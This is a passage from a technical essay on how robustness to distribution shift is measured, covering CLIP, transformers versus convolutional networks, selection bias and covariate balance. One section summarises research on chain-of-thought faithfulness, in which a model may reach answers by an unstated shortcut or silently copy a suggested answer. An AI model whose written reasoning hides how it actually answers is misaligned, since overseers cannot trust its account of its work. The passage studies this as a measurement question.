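This replaces the line with a plane. They fitted it to models trained on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They also made a separate comparison with CLIP models trained on part of LAION. Average effective robustness over four shifted test sets, in points, was:

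| Comparison | Training data | ImageNet as the only original set | Two original sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The advantage of the CLIP models nearly vanishes. The fitting explains little of this reduction, even though a plane tends to pass close to the models it was fitted to, because Shi and colleagues also found a large drop in models they had not used in the fit. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects.

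Whether the correction is fair depends on what is claimed to make models robust. A model's accuracy on YFCC, given its accuracy on ImageNet, strongly suggests which of the two datasets it was trained on, so adjusting for both accuracies comes close to adjusting for the training data. That is the right adjustment if the claim is that CLIP's training method makes models robust. But if the claim is that a broader collection of images makes them robust, the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured, just as adjusting for blur would remove part of the harm from fog.

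### What made CLIP robust?

In early tests, OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lost about 12. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains a model to match each image with its own caption.

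To test whether captions improve robustness, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained CLIP models on the photographs with these captions, and ordinary classifiers on the same photographs with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line on most shifts, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models. Since the images were identical, the captions by themselves had added little or no robustness.

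They also trained a model on YFCC using almost no language, first on the images alone and then on class labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to CLIP's 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar too. Other contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness when they used only ImageNet images. Some text prompts seemed to increase effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses produced the same increase.

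Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, which is evidence against size as the cause. The remaining candidate was the distribution of the training images. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to greater diversity, but their experiments don't establish which property of the distribution matters. A diverse collection may teach a model more general features, or may simply contain images like those in the shifted test sets.

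### Sketches in the training data

LAION contains many sketches, so a CLIP model trained on LAION may have already seen images similar to those in a sketch test set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested how much this helps by removing training images that closely resembled the test images. They started from about 200 million LAION images plus the ImageNet training set. For each sketch in ImageNet-Sketch, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than any ImageNet training image was, which removed 8.3 million images in total.

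A CLIP model scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch when trained without images that closely matched the test images, compared with 50.2% when trained with them. An ImageNet model with the same baseline accuracy, 68.3%, would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the method left many other sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats.

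Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style. They labelled images by hand as natural images or renditions, such as sketches and paintings, with a third class for ambiguous cases. They then trained classifiers to sort LAION, and found that at least 6.4% of the images in a training set from the 2023 study were still renditions, even though that set had excluded close matches to six test sets. With the new classifiers, they assembled 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on them. They compared this model with others trained on the same number of images:

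| Training images | Accuracy on natural test sets | Accuracy on rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Leaving out renditions nearly halved accuracy on rendition test sets and barely affected accuracy on natural ones. The comparison between the first two rows is the cleanest, because the random sample also contained ambiguous images that the other two training sets excluded. The model trained on the random sample scored slightly higher on renditions than on natural images, so for that model the renditions hardly look like a shift at all. (The test sets also differ in difficulty, so the two averages are not directly comparable.)

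The 2024 study's results are consistent with the 2023 study's conclusion that close matches could not fully explain CLIP's performance. Much of CLIP's performance on renditions seems to come from training on other renditions, which would explain why removing only the near matches lowered it so little. The 2023 study had instead suggested that the scale and diversity of the training data taught CLIP more general features. In the 2024 study, the researchers set the classifiers to be correct for 98% of the images they accepted, so the natural training set may still contain roughly a million images of other kinds. A model that had never seen a rendition might therefore do even worse on them.

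Models trained only on natural images kept part of CLIP's advantage. On three shifted sets of natural photographs (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), they had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Renditions were therefore not the source of CLIP's advantage on these sets, though LAION may also contain many photographs similar to those in these sets.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

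Another dispute concerned the design of the network. A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, while a vision transformer divides the image into patches and uses self-attention to combine information across them. Early studies reported that transformers were more robust. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these studies often compared a convolutional network of about 25 million parameters with a transformer of about 86 million. The models' *training recipes* also differed, for example in data, training length and augmentation (random changes to the training images).

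Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. After equally long training, the two scored 76.9% and 76.8% on ImageNet. Because these baseline accuracies were nearly equal, the models would rank the same whether robustness was measured in percentage points, as a proportion of baseline accuracy or as effective robustness.

They first tested resistance to attacks that alter images to cause mistakes. DeiT-S did better, but ResNet-50 caught up when it borrowed parts of the transformer's setup:

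| Attack | DeiT-S | ResNet-50, usual setup | ResNet-50, borrowed parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to pixels, after training on attacked images | 35.5% | 26.4% | 35.5% |
| Textured patches | 47.7% | 19.7% | 52.4% |

The convolutional network was given the transformer's activation function, a simple operation inside the network, for attacks that make small pixel changes. For patch attacks, it was given the transformer's data augmentation instead. The apparent advantage of transformers under attack therefore came from choices that a convolutional network could share.

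The result for distribution shift was different. With the default recipes, DeiT-S led by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A and by 4.7 on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images keep their shapes but lose their local textures. Bai and colleagues report that after they aligned the recipes, transformers kept a substantial advantage on shifted data, and that other training choices made little difference. They attribute the advantage mainly to the self-attention-like architecture.

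Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to equalising the training recipes. Giving two architectures the same recipe isn't necessarily fair, because it may suit one and handicap the other. Bai and colleagues saw this in their own experiments. When they trained DeiT-S on attacked images with the convolutional recipe, its accuracy fell by 6.6 points on ordinary images and by 8.4 points under one attack. When they trained ResNet-50 with the optimiser used for transformers, its training collapsed.

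Training models with the same recipe can also make their baseline accuracies unequal. With the convolutional recipe, DeiT-S scored 59.9% on ordinary images and 31.9% under attack, while ResNet-50 scored 66.8% and 32.3%. The two had nearly equal accuracy under attack, but DeiT-S had lost 28.0 points and ResNet-50 34.5. A researcher therefore cannot always hold both the recipe and baseline accuracy fixed. A study of architecture's effect under a given recipe should use that recipe for every model, while a study of what each architecture can achieve should use the recipe that suits each one best, with equal effort spent on finding it.

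These experiments are several years old, and newer work has not settled the question. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) accepts that many early comparisons were unfair, but still describes transformers as strong on natural shifts. It cites ImageNet-A accuracies of 28.1% for transformers and 6.5% for comparable convolutional models, a 4.3-fold improvement. The choice of scale matters here too, since the same figures amount to only 23% fewer errors. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) ranks transformers above convolutional networks on a measure of how much a model relies on robust features, but notes that the best convolutional networks can match them on benchmarks.

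Holding the training data fixed can remove the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tests whether models can recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. Among models trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% accuracy and transformers 31.2%, which was not a statistically significant difference. This is one unusual task, and the figures are accuracies rather than drops in accuracy, so they do not contradict Bai and colleagues' results on other shifts.

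### Language models

For language models, the evidence again points to training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models from different stages of training. They measured *loss*, which is high when a model gives the correct text a low probability. For each kind of model, they plotted the loss on one dataset against the loss on another, and fitted the curve

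$$L_y \approx K(L_x - E_x)^\kappa + E_y.$$

Here $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the two losses, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses achievable with that training data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ describe the shape of the curve. As with effective robustness, a training change that only makes a model better or worse overall moves it along the curve, while a change in how well it transfers to other data moves it to a new curve.

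Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially, but switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which processes text without self-attention, barely moved it. Model size, context length and optimiser settings also had little or no effect. Some downloaded models fell away from the expected curves. The researchers suspect that these models handle their vocabulary differently, so training details may sometimes affect the curve.

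If two models differ in both architecture and training data, a difference in how well they transfer is therefore more likely to come from the data. But the study measured loss, not drops in accuracy, and its test sets were separate tasks, not shifted versions of an original set. The models the researchers trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. Their main graphs also use a single dataset for the horizontal axis, whatever the models trained on. They report that this choice doesn't affect their results, but given Shi and colleagues' reversal, it would be risky to use one such graph to decide *which* training data make a model more robust.

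Distribution shift is also harder to define for a language model. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of defining a natural distribution of language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, yet fail when the user's goals or the form of the interaction change. A dialect, for instance, may be a shift for one model but already be in another's training data.

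Shi and colleagues' correction would require a test set that matches each model's training data. They acknowledge that it cannot be applied directly to models whose developers keep those data private. Buyers can still compare such models' accuracy on the questions that matter to them. But if one model loses less accuracy than another under distribution shift, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it handles unfamiliar questions better or was trained on more questions like those in the new test.

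## Selecting examples, subgroups or models by their results

The differences between test sets and between models described so far exist before anyone looks at a score. Researchers can also create differences by using scores to choose which examples, subgroups or models to compare.

### Keeping only the questions a model first got right

A common way to measure robustness is to take the questions that a model answers correctly in their original form, change them, and report the share that it still gets right. This seems reasonable, because a model can't lose an answer it never had. But each model then takes a different test. In this invented example, models A and B both start with the same 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

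| Questions | A first right | A still right | A keeps | B first right | B still right | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 95 | 95.0% | 90 | 81 | 90.0% |
| Hard | 80 | 48 | 60.0% | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| All | 180 | 143 | 79.4% | 110 | 91 | 82.7% |

A keeps a larger share of its right answers than B on both easy and hard questions, but B keeps a larger share overall. This is a Simpson reversal, and it occurs even though both models started with the same 200 questions. B got most of the hard questions wrong at the start, so it had few right answers on hard questions to lose. They make up only 18% of its initial right answers, compared with 44% of A's.

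Whether the first answer is right is a collider, a common effect of the model and the difficulty of the question:

$$\text{model} \rightarrow \text{first answer right} \leftarrow \text{difficulty}.$$

Both models get the same questions, so model and question difficulty are unrelated in the full set of answers. Keeping only the right answers makes them related, because a weak model's right answers come mostly from easy questions.

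Giving easy and hard questions equal weight corrects the reversal in the table, since A then keeps 77.5% and B 70%. But this correction doesn't always work, because selecting the questions each model first got right can also make difficulty differ within a stratum. Suppose the 20 hard questions that B first got right are easier than the other hard questions, and that A first got them right too. A might keep 18 of those 20 and 30 of the other 60 hard questions it first got right, which adds up to the 48 in the table. On the hard questions that both models first got right, A then keeps 90% and B 50%. The stratified figures of 60% and 50% greatly understate A's lead, because A's figure includes much harder questions than B's.

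A researcher could instead compare the models on only the questions that both initially got right. Using the same questions for both models rules out a Simpson reversal over difficulty. But if A initially got every question right that B did, this leaves 110 questions, of which 90 are easy, so the result provides little evidence about hard ones.

Luck is another source of bias. Suppose one model reliably answers 80 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly, another reliably answers 40, and both choose at random on the rest. On average they get 85 and 55 right. On an equally difficult second version, they reliably answer the same questions and choose at random again on the rest, so their expected scores don't change. But on average the stronger model keeps about 96% of its right answers and the weaker one about 80%, because more of the weaker model's right answers were lucky. This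 is regression to the mean again, as with ImageNet-V2. The raw drop in accuracy avoids this bias because it also counts answers that change from wrong to right.

### Correctness conditioning in tests of written reasoning

In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured the effect of this kind of selection on real language models. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and it is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. One test of faithfulness is to change a step and see whether the answer changes as it should. Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers on faithfulness and related topics and found that some analyses count only problems the model first got right, while others count all of them. They chose the papers by hand, so the review doesn't show how common each practice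 is.

Their own test used arithmetic problems made of linked integer operations. For each problem, they made an edited version with one intermediate value changed and used a program to calculate the new answer. They could therefore score the edited version of every problem, including those the model had first got wrong. They presented the edited version as a separate task, so their measure is accuracy on edited problems. That measure may not capture the faithfulness of the original reasoning, but it makes the results directly relevant to robustness.

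As with the paired test sets, let $c$ be 1 if a model gets the original problem right and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c'$ be the same for the edited version. Write $E$ for an average over all problems. The gap between the score on selected problems and the score on all problems is

$$P(c'=1 \mid c=1) - P(c'=1) = \frac{E[cc']}{E[c]} - E[c'] = \frac{\text{Cov}(c,c')}{P(c=1)}.$$

This needs no assumptions about why the answers are right or wrong. The gap is zero if success on the original says nothing about success on the edited version, or if the model gets every original right. It is positive if the two successes tend to go together, as one would expect. The results, in per cent, were:

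| Model | Problems | Originals right | Edited right, all problems | Edited right, selected problems | Gap, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0 | 44.0 | 45.6 | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 58.6 | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

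All four gaps are positive, though only two are individually significant. The gaps are larger for the two models that got fewer originals right. Selection also changes the order of the models, moving DeepSeek-V4-Pro from first across all problems to third on the selected ones. The top three scores on the selected problems are within 0.7 points of each other, so this is no evidence of a real reversal.

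Since Pan and Pan knew the score on all problems, they could check whether adjusting the score on the selected problems would have recovered it. For GLM-5.3, they reweighted the selected problems to match the original mix of operation counts, a natural measure of difficulty. The score fell from 58.1% to 56.4% with one method of estimating the weights and to 55.5% with another, but the score on all problems was 50.7%. A researcher who had only the selected problems would have removed about a quarter or a third of the bias, depending on the method, and could not have known how much remained.

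They also split the gap with the law of total covariance:

$$\text{Cov}(c,c') = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(E[c \mid z],\,E[c' \mid z])}_{\text{between strata}} + \underbrace{E[\text{Cov}(c,c' \mid z)]}_{\text{within strata}},$$

where $z$ is the number of operations. The first term is large if the strata with high scores on the originals also have high scores on the edited versions. It accounted for 3.1 of GLM-5.3's 7.4 points, or 42.8%, with a wide interval of 26.8% to 69.1%. The other 4.2 points arose among problems with the same number of operations. When Pan and Pan stratified the same problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the between-strata share was only 26.6%.

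The repair worked poorly partly because operation count is a rough measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3 solved 55.3% of the edited problems with 11 operations, the highest count, but only 32.0% of those with seven. Pan and Pan suggest that the longest problems may have had simpler structures, or that the difference was due to chance.

They also worked out when selecting for right answers can reverse a ranking of models by faithfulness. In their theory, a right answer can come from the written reasoning or from a *shortcut*, which is some other route. One simulated model relies on its reasoning for 70% of problems and has a shortcut for 1%. The other relies on its reasoning for 45% and has a shortcut for 90%. The first is therefore more faithful over all problems (70% against 45%) but less faithful over the problems answered correctly (30.8% against 50.4%).

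This reversal depends on the strange assumption that a model using reasoning without a shortcut solves only 1 in 1,000 problems, although a model using neither solves 5%. Pan and Pan kept the first of the two compared models fixed and tried 39,999 settings for the second. Under this assumption, the ranking reversed in 40.6% of the settings. It reversed in only 3.6% when reasoning alone succeeded 5% of the time, in three settings at a 10% success rate, and in six at 20%.

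Results from the real models also give little support to the shortcut explanation. Each problem came with a suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong, and Pan and Pan found no sign in the main runs that the models used it, though their check would miss a model that copied a correct suggestion without saying so. A simple version of the shortcut explanation also predicted gaps 6 to 12 times as large as the real ones. The bias is well established for GLM-5.3, but its cause is mostly unknown. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every problem when possible, which avoids the need to know the cause.

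### Test sets built from one model's errors

Researchers sometimes do the opposite and keep only examples that a model gets wrong, which is called *adversarial filtering*. The best-known dataset made this way is ImageNet-A, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2019. They collected new photographs and discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly.

Testing models only on examples that one of them got wrong biases the comparison against that model. Suppose that models A and B each classify 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly. Both are wrong on 200, and each is wrong on another 100 that the other gets right. If a researcher keeps only the 300 photographs that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 33%. If the researcher keeps only B's errors instead, A scores 33% and B scores 0%. The selection alone produces these differences, since the models are equally accurate on the full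 collection.

Filtering for A's errors also puts models that make similar mistakes at a disadvantage. A third model that is also right on 700 photographs, but wrong on 270 of the 300 that A got wrong, scores 10% on the filtered set. Stratifying or reweighting that set cannot remove this bias. A is wrong on every photograph in it, so its accuracy is zero in every stratum.

This filtering complicates the comparison of transformers and convolutional networks. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the transformer's lead over ResNet-50 was about twice as large on ImageNet-A as on Stylized-ImageNet, which was not filtered by a model's errors. The two sets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from the filter. The same doubt applies to the 4.3-fold advantage on ImageNet-A that *In Transformer We Trust?* cites. A fairer test would repeat the filtering with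 a transformer. If transformers still led on photographs chosen for a transformer's errors, the filter could not explain that lead.

Measuring effective robustness doesn't remove the disadvantage that filtering creates for models similar to the one used as the filter. If most of the reference models are similar to it, they will score badly on the filtered set, and the fitted line will predict a low score for every model. A model with a different design or different training data, such as CLIP, may then appear more robust than it would on an unfiltered set.

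### Accuracy on the line and OODSelect

Subgroups of examples raise a related problem. Effective robustness relies on the trend that models with higher original accuracy usually have higher shifted accuracy too, which Miller and colleagues named *accuracy on the line* in 2021. Many researchers took this trend as a sign that models seldom rely on *spurious correlations*, features that help on the original data but mislead on the shifted data. For example, daylight might help a model recognise bobcats at one camera but hurt at another that took most of its photographs at night in infrared.

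Salaudeen and colleagues designed OODSelect to find subsets of the shifted data in which the trend runs the other way. It works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the original data. The study used between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset.
2. Record each model's accuracy on the original test set, and whether it classifies each shifted example correctly.
3. Give every shifted example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and compute each model's accuracy on the weighted examples.
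4. Adjust the weights step by step to minimise
$$\text{corr}(\text{original accuracy},\ \text{weighted shifted accuracy}) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$
where $S$ is the desired size of the subset and $\lambda$ sets how strictly the search must respect it.

The search therefore targets examples on which the generally better models do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues counted a trend as reversed if the correlation was −0.3 or lower. For each shifted test set, the table gives the largest subset that met this condition. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

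| Shifted test set | Largest reversed subset | Share of the set | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour patches, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour patches, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
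| Camera-trap animals | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions. This holds for most rows, but the rank correlation is positive in the subsets for hospital 5 and sketches, where a minority of models may have produced the negative correlations.

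The size of a reversed subset can also mislead, because a small part of its examples may cause the reversal. In a reversed subset of 55,000 X-rays, better models may do worse on far fewer than 55,000. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 examples falls by 10 points from the weakest model to the strongest. Adding 9,000 examples that every model classifies correctly leaves the order of the models and the rank correlation unchanged, but shrinks the fall in accuracy from 10 points to 1. The correlation therefore doesn't show how many points the better models lose.

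### Does the search guarantee a reversal?

One objection is that a search for reversed trends will find them whether or not they mean anything. Among tens of thousands of examples, some will favour the weaker models in any particular group by chance, and a search could select those examples and produce a negative correlation from noise.

Salaudeen and colleagues answer this version of the objection well. They ran the search on 60% of the models, tuned it on another 20%, and computed the correlations on the remaining 20%. A pattern due to chance in the first group should have disappeared in the last. Nearly all random subsets of the same size still showed a clearly positive correlation, so a smaller sample alone does not reverse the trend.

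Many of the held-out models were close relatives of those used in the search, with the same architecture but different training settings. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore also split the models so that no architecture family appeared in both groups. They report that the reversal was weaker but remained, and their example is the chest X-rays, the dataset with the strongest reversals. The reversal did not extend to vision-language models, which match images with text and had not been trained specifically on the original data. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This fits with the other models having learned misleading features from the original data. It also means that the reversal depends on both the examples and the training data, so a subset may be a poor test of models trained on other data.

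In all of these checks, the held-out models classified the same X-rays that the search had selected. The results are good evidence that those X-rays favour the less accurate models of this kind, but they don't show that X-rays from new patients would too. Testing that would require defining the subset without using the models' answers, for example by diagnosis or type of scanner, and applying the definition to new patients.

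The available descriptions are too weak for that. In the chest X-rays, one category of lung-lining abnormality accounts for 68% of the selected examples and 61% of the full set, and a doctor could not use that difference to tell which patients to worry about. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe the selected photographs in three other datasets, and found the descriptions inconsistent. They do show that subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would, but all of the subsets came from the same search over the same examples, so some overlap is expected.

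Wrong labels are another possible cause. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled as sick, a model that classifies it correctly loses a point. A subset with many wrong labels would therefore favour worse models even without a spurious correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because they selected the examples that most models got wrong and found correlations near zero. Yet their detailed results include a correlation of −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays, and a rank correlation of −0.74 for the 2,500 most misclassified patches from hospital 5. Selecting misclassified examples can therefore produce part of the effect, and wrong labels remain a possible cause.

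Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers treat the large subsets as test sets in their own right. This makes sense for studying a failure or developing a remedy, but for ranking models it has the same defect as ImageNet-A, because the search picks out examples that count against the more accurate models. A researcher who looks through subgroups by hand until a favourite model wins makes the same kind of selection on a smaller scale, and must at least correct for the number of subgroups tried.

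### Selecting the models

The choice of models can also hide a reversed trend. Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, a paper first posted in 2022 and published in 2023, argue that this happened in earlier studies. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, which here mean the original and shifted data.)

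They began with ten networks that the creators of WILDS had trained on the tumour patches, differing only in their random starting points. They retrained the last layer of each network with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, the classifiers that did better on the original data tended to do worse at the new hospital. Another 24,000 classifiers, penalised for relying on the same features as one another, covered a wider range of accuracies and made the pattern clearer. In some cases, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the original data and then fell.

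The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical band, with similar accuracies on the original data and widely varying accuracies on the shifted data. Fixing the length of training removed much of the variation within each network, and pooling the networks added differences between them. A researcher who saw only this plot would report no trade-off between the two accuracies.

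Selecting models by their original accuracy has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues criticise one study that kept only the models with the best original accuracy, and another that tuned all its models for original accuracy. The second study found no correlation between original and shifted accuracy, but all of its methods scored 98% or 99% on the original data, so it could hardly have found a trend in either direction.

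Teney and colleagues also made choices based on results. They picked the strength of the penalty because it gave a wide range of original accuracies, and some of their patterns are visible only in enlarged plots. But widening that range doesn't by itself create a downward trend, and they found inverse trends on four of five further datasets without using the penalty. One of these, Waterbirds, is artificial. Most of its training images show a bird against the usual background for its kind, and shifted performance was measured as accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, so a trade-off there is unsurprising. Another consists of abstracts of scientific preprints from different periods. The results establish that inverse trends occur in real data, though Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate how often.

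A change in mix can produce an inverse trend without any other shift. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which one subpopulation supplied about 90% of the training examples and another 10%. The original test data had the same proportions, while the shifted test set was half and half. If a model's accuracies on the majority and minority are $M$ and $m$, then

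$$\text{original accuracy} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad \text{shifted accuracy} = 0.5M + 0.5m.$$

Suppose one model scores 90% on the majority and 70% on the minority, and another scores 96% and 60%. The second model scores higher on the original mix (92.4% against 88%) but lower on the shifted mix (78% against 80%). Neither model's accuracy changes within either subpopulation, so the difference in their raw drops is entirely a composition effect.

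Liang and colleagues found that the models' accuracies on the majority and minority subpopulations followed a curve. The curve was more pronounced in the three datasets with spurious correlations, such as one in which most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. Along some parts of the curve, accuracy on the minority fell steadily as accuracy on the majority rose. A straight line fitted to models from one part of such a curve will give the wrong shifted accuracy for models from another part, so a model's effective robustness can depend on which reference models the researcher chose.

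## Testing a claimed advantage

It is easier to avoid choosing examples or models by their results if the researcher settles the comparison before looking at any scores. The worked reversal shows how such a test would run. Suppose that each test set has 1,000 questions and that the two models score exactly as before:

| Stratum | Original questions | Shifted questions | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
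|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 400 | 80% → 74% | 95% → 92% |
| Hard | 100 | 600 | 76% → 70% | 55% → 52% |

A loses 8 points in total and B loses 23, although A loses 6 points in each stratum and B only 3.

### Fixing the question and the covariates

A testable version of the claim is that B loses fewer percentage points of accuracy than A under the shift, on a mix of 90% easy and 10% hard questions. The claim must include the scale because A's errors on easy questions grow by a smaller proportion than B's. It must also include the mix, and the original set's mix makes sense here if users mostly ask easy questions.

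The researcher then lists the covariates, gives a reason for each, and records each stratum's boundaries. Moving the boundary between the easy and hard strata after seeing the scores would be another way of selecting by results.

The difficulty labels should also come from a source other than A and B. The human error rates in *KCSAT-ML* existed before any model took the exam. Item response theory, by contrast, estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability from the same answers, which often come from the models under test. But an outside label is only a rough guide to what models find hard. Human error rates explained 27% of the variation between questions in models' average accuracy when the models reasoned little, and 18% when they reasoned at length. The points that examiners assigned to each question explained 15% and 5%. This is a good reason to prefer human error rates to point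 values, and a researcher can make that choice without looking at A's or B's scores.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of language models that judge research proposals, fixing their prompts and analysis code before each stage. In one unplanned contrast, which was significant, a list of a proposal's real defects seemed to narrow the gap between two versions of a judge by 0.21 standard deviations more than a mismatched list did. When they repeated the comparison as a planned test on a third pair of judges, the estimate was −0.08 (95% interval −0.49 to 0.33). This interval includes the first estimate, so the replication does not refute it, but the result no longer supports a general claim.

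### Reporting balance

The next step is to show how far the two test sets differ on each covariate, before and after adjustment. The usual measure is the *standardised mean difference* (SMD),

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{|\bar{x}_P - \bar{x}_Q|}{\sqrt{(s_P^2 + s_Q^2)/2}},$$

where $\bar{x}_P$ and $\bar{x}_Q$ are the covariate's averages in the original and shifted sets, and $s_P^2$ and $s_Q^2$ are its variances. For a yes-or-no property with share $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. The share of hard questions is 10% in one set and 60% in the other, so the SMD is $0.5/\sqrt{(0.09+0.24)/2} = 1.23$. Reweighting the shifted set to the original mix brings it to zero.

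Researchers commonly accept any standardized mean difference below 0.1. *Assessing Distributional Covariate Balance After Weighting* (2026) calls this threshold a convention, not an empirically established boundary. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) found no consensus on a threshold and suggested that the acceptable imbalance depends on how strongly the covariate predicts the outcome.

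The bias from a covariate imbalance depends on how unequally the covariate affects the two models. If 13.2% of the shifted questions were hard, compared with 10% of the original ones, the standardized mean difference (SMD) would be just 0.1, which most researchers would accept. But B's gap between easy and hard questions is 36 points wider than A's, so the extra 3.2 percentage points of hard questions would add about 1.2 points to B's drop relative to A's. That could hide more than a third of B's 3-point advantage.

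The threshold can also be too strict for small sets, which can easily fail it by chance. According to Austin, when two independent samples of size $n$ come from the same population, the standardised difference in a continuous covariate falls within $\pm 1.96\sqrt{2/n}$ in 95% of cases. This range is ±0.09 for sets of 1,000 and ±0.28 for sets of 100. More covariates make a chance failure more likely. In an example from *Pseudo P-values for Assessing Covariate Balance in a Finite Study Population* (2024), with 40 people in each group and 20 covariates, only about 0.7% of random samples would count as balanced, even with a looser cutoff of 0.2.

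Two sets of questions can have the same average length but different distributions of length. If every original question has 100 words, while half of the shifted ones have 50 and half have 150, the SMD for length is zero. A model that struggles only with the longest questions would still lose accuracy on the shifted set. *Assessing Distributional Covariate Balance After Weighting* describes the ratio of the two variances as a complement to the SMD. This ratio would reveal the difference, but the two measures together still do not describe the whole distribution. Listing the share of examples in each stratum is often clearer.

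Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, ran such checks on 500 matched pairs of prompts, which they used to study the components of a small language model. Prompt length was balanced, with an SMD of 0.04, but the kind of fact requested had a Cramér's V (a measure of association for categories) of 0.23, above their threshold of 0.10. Random pairing gave 0.17, so much of the apparent imbalance may be noise. After they reweighted the pairs to remove the imbalance, the same component still ranked first.

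They also reported an *effective sample size*, which shows how much information remains after weighting:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective size was 350 of their 500 pairs before they trimmed extreme weights. In this example, reweighting the shifted set to match the original mix gives each easy question a weight of 2.25 and each hard one a weight of 0.17, which reduces the effective size from 1,000 to 490. Reweighting the original set to match the shifted mix would reduce its effective size to 265.

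An adjustment can fail even when the balance table looks good. In one simulation in *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures* (2025), weighting brought the covariates' standardised differences well below 0.1, but the estimated effect still had a large bias, especially in smaller samples.

### The claim is an interaction

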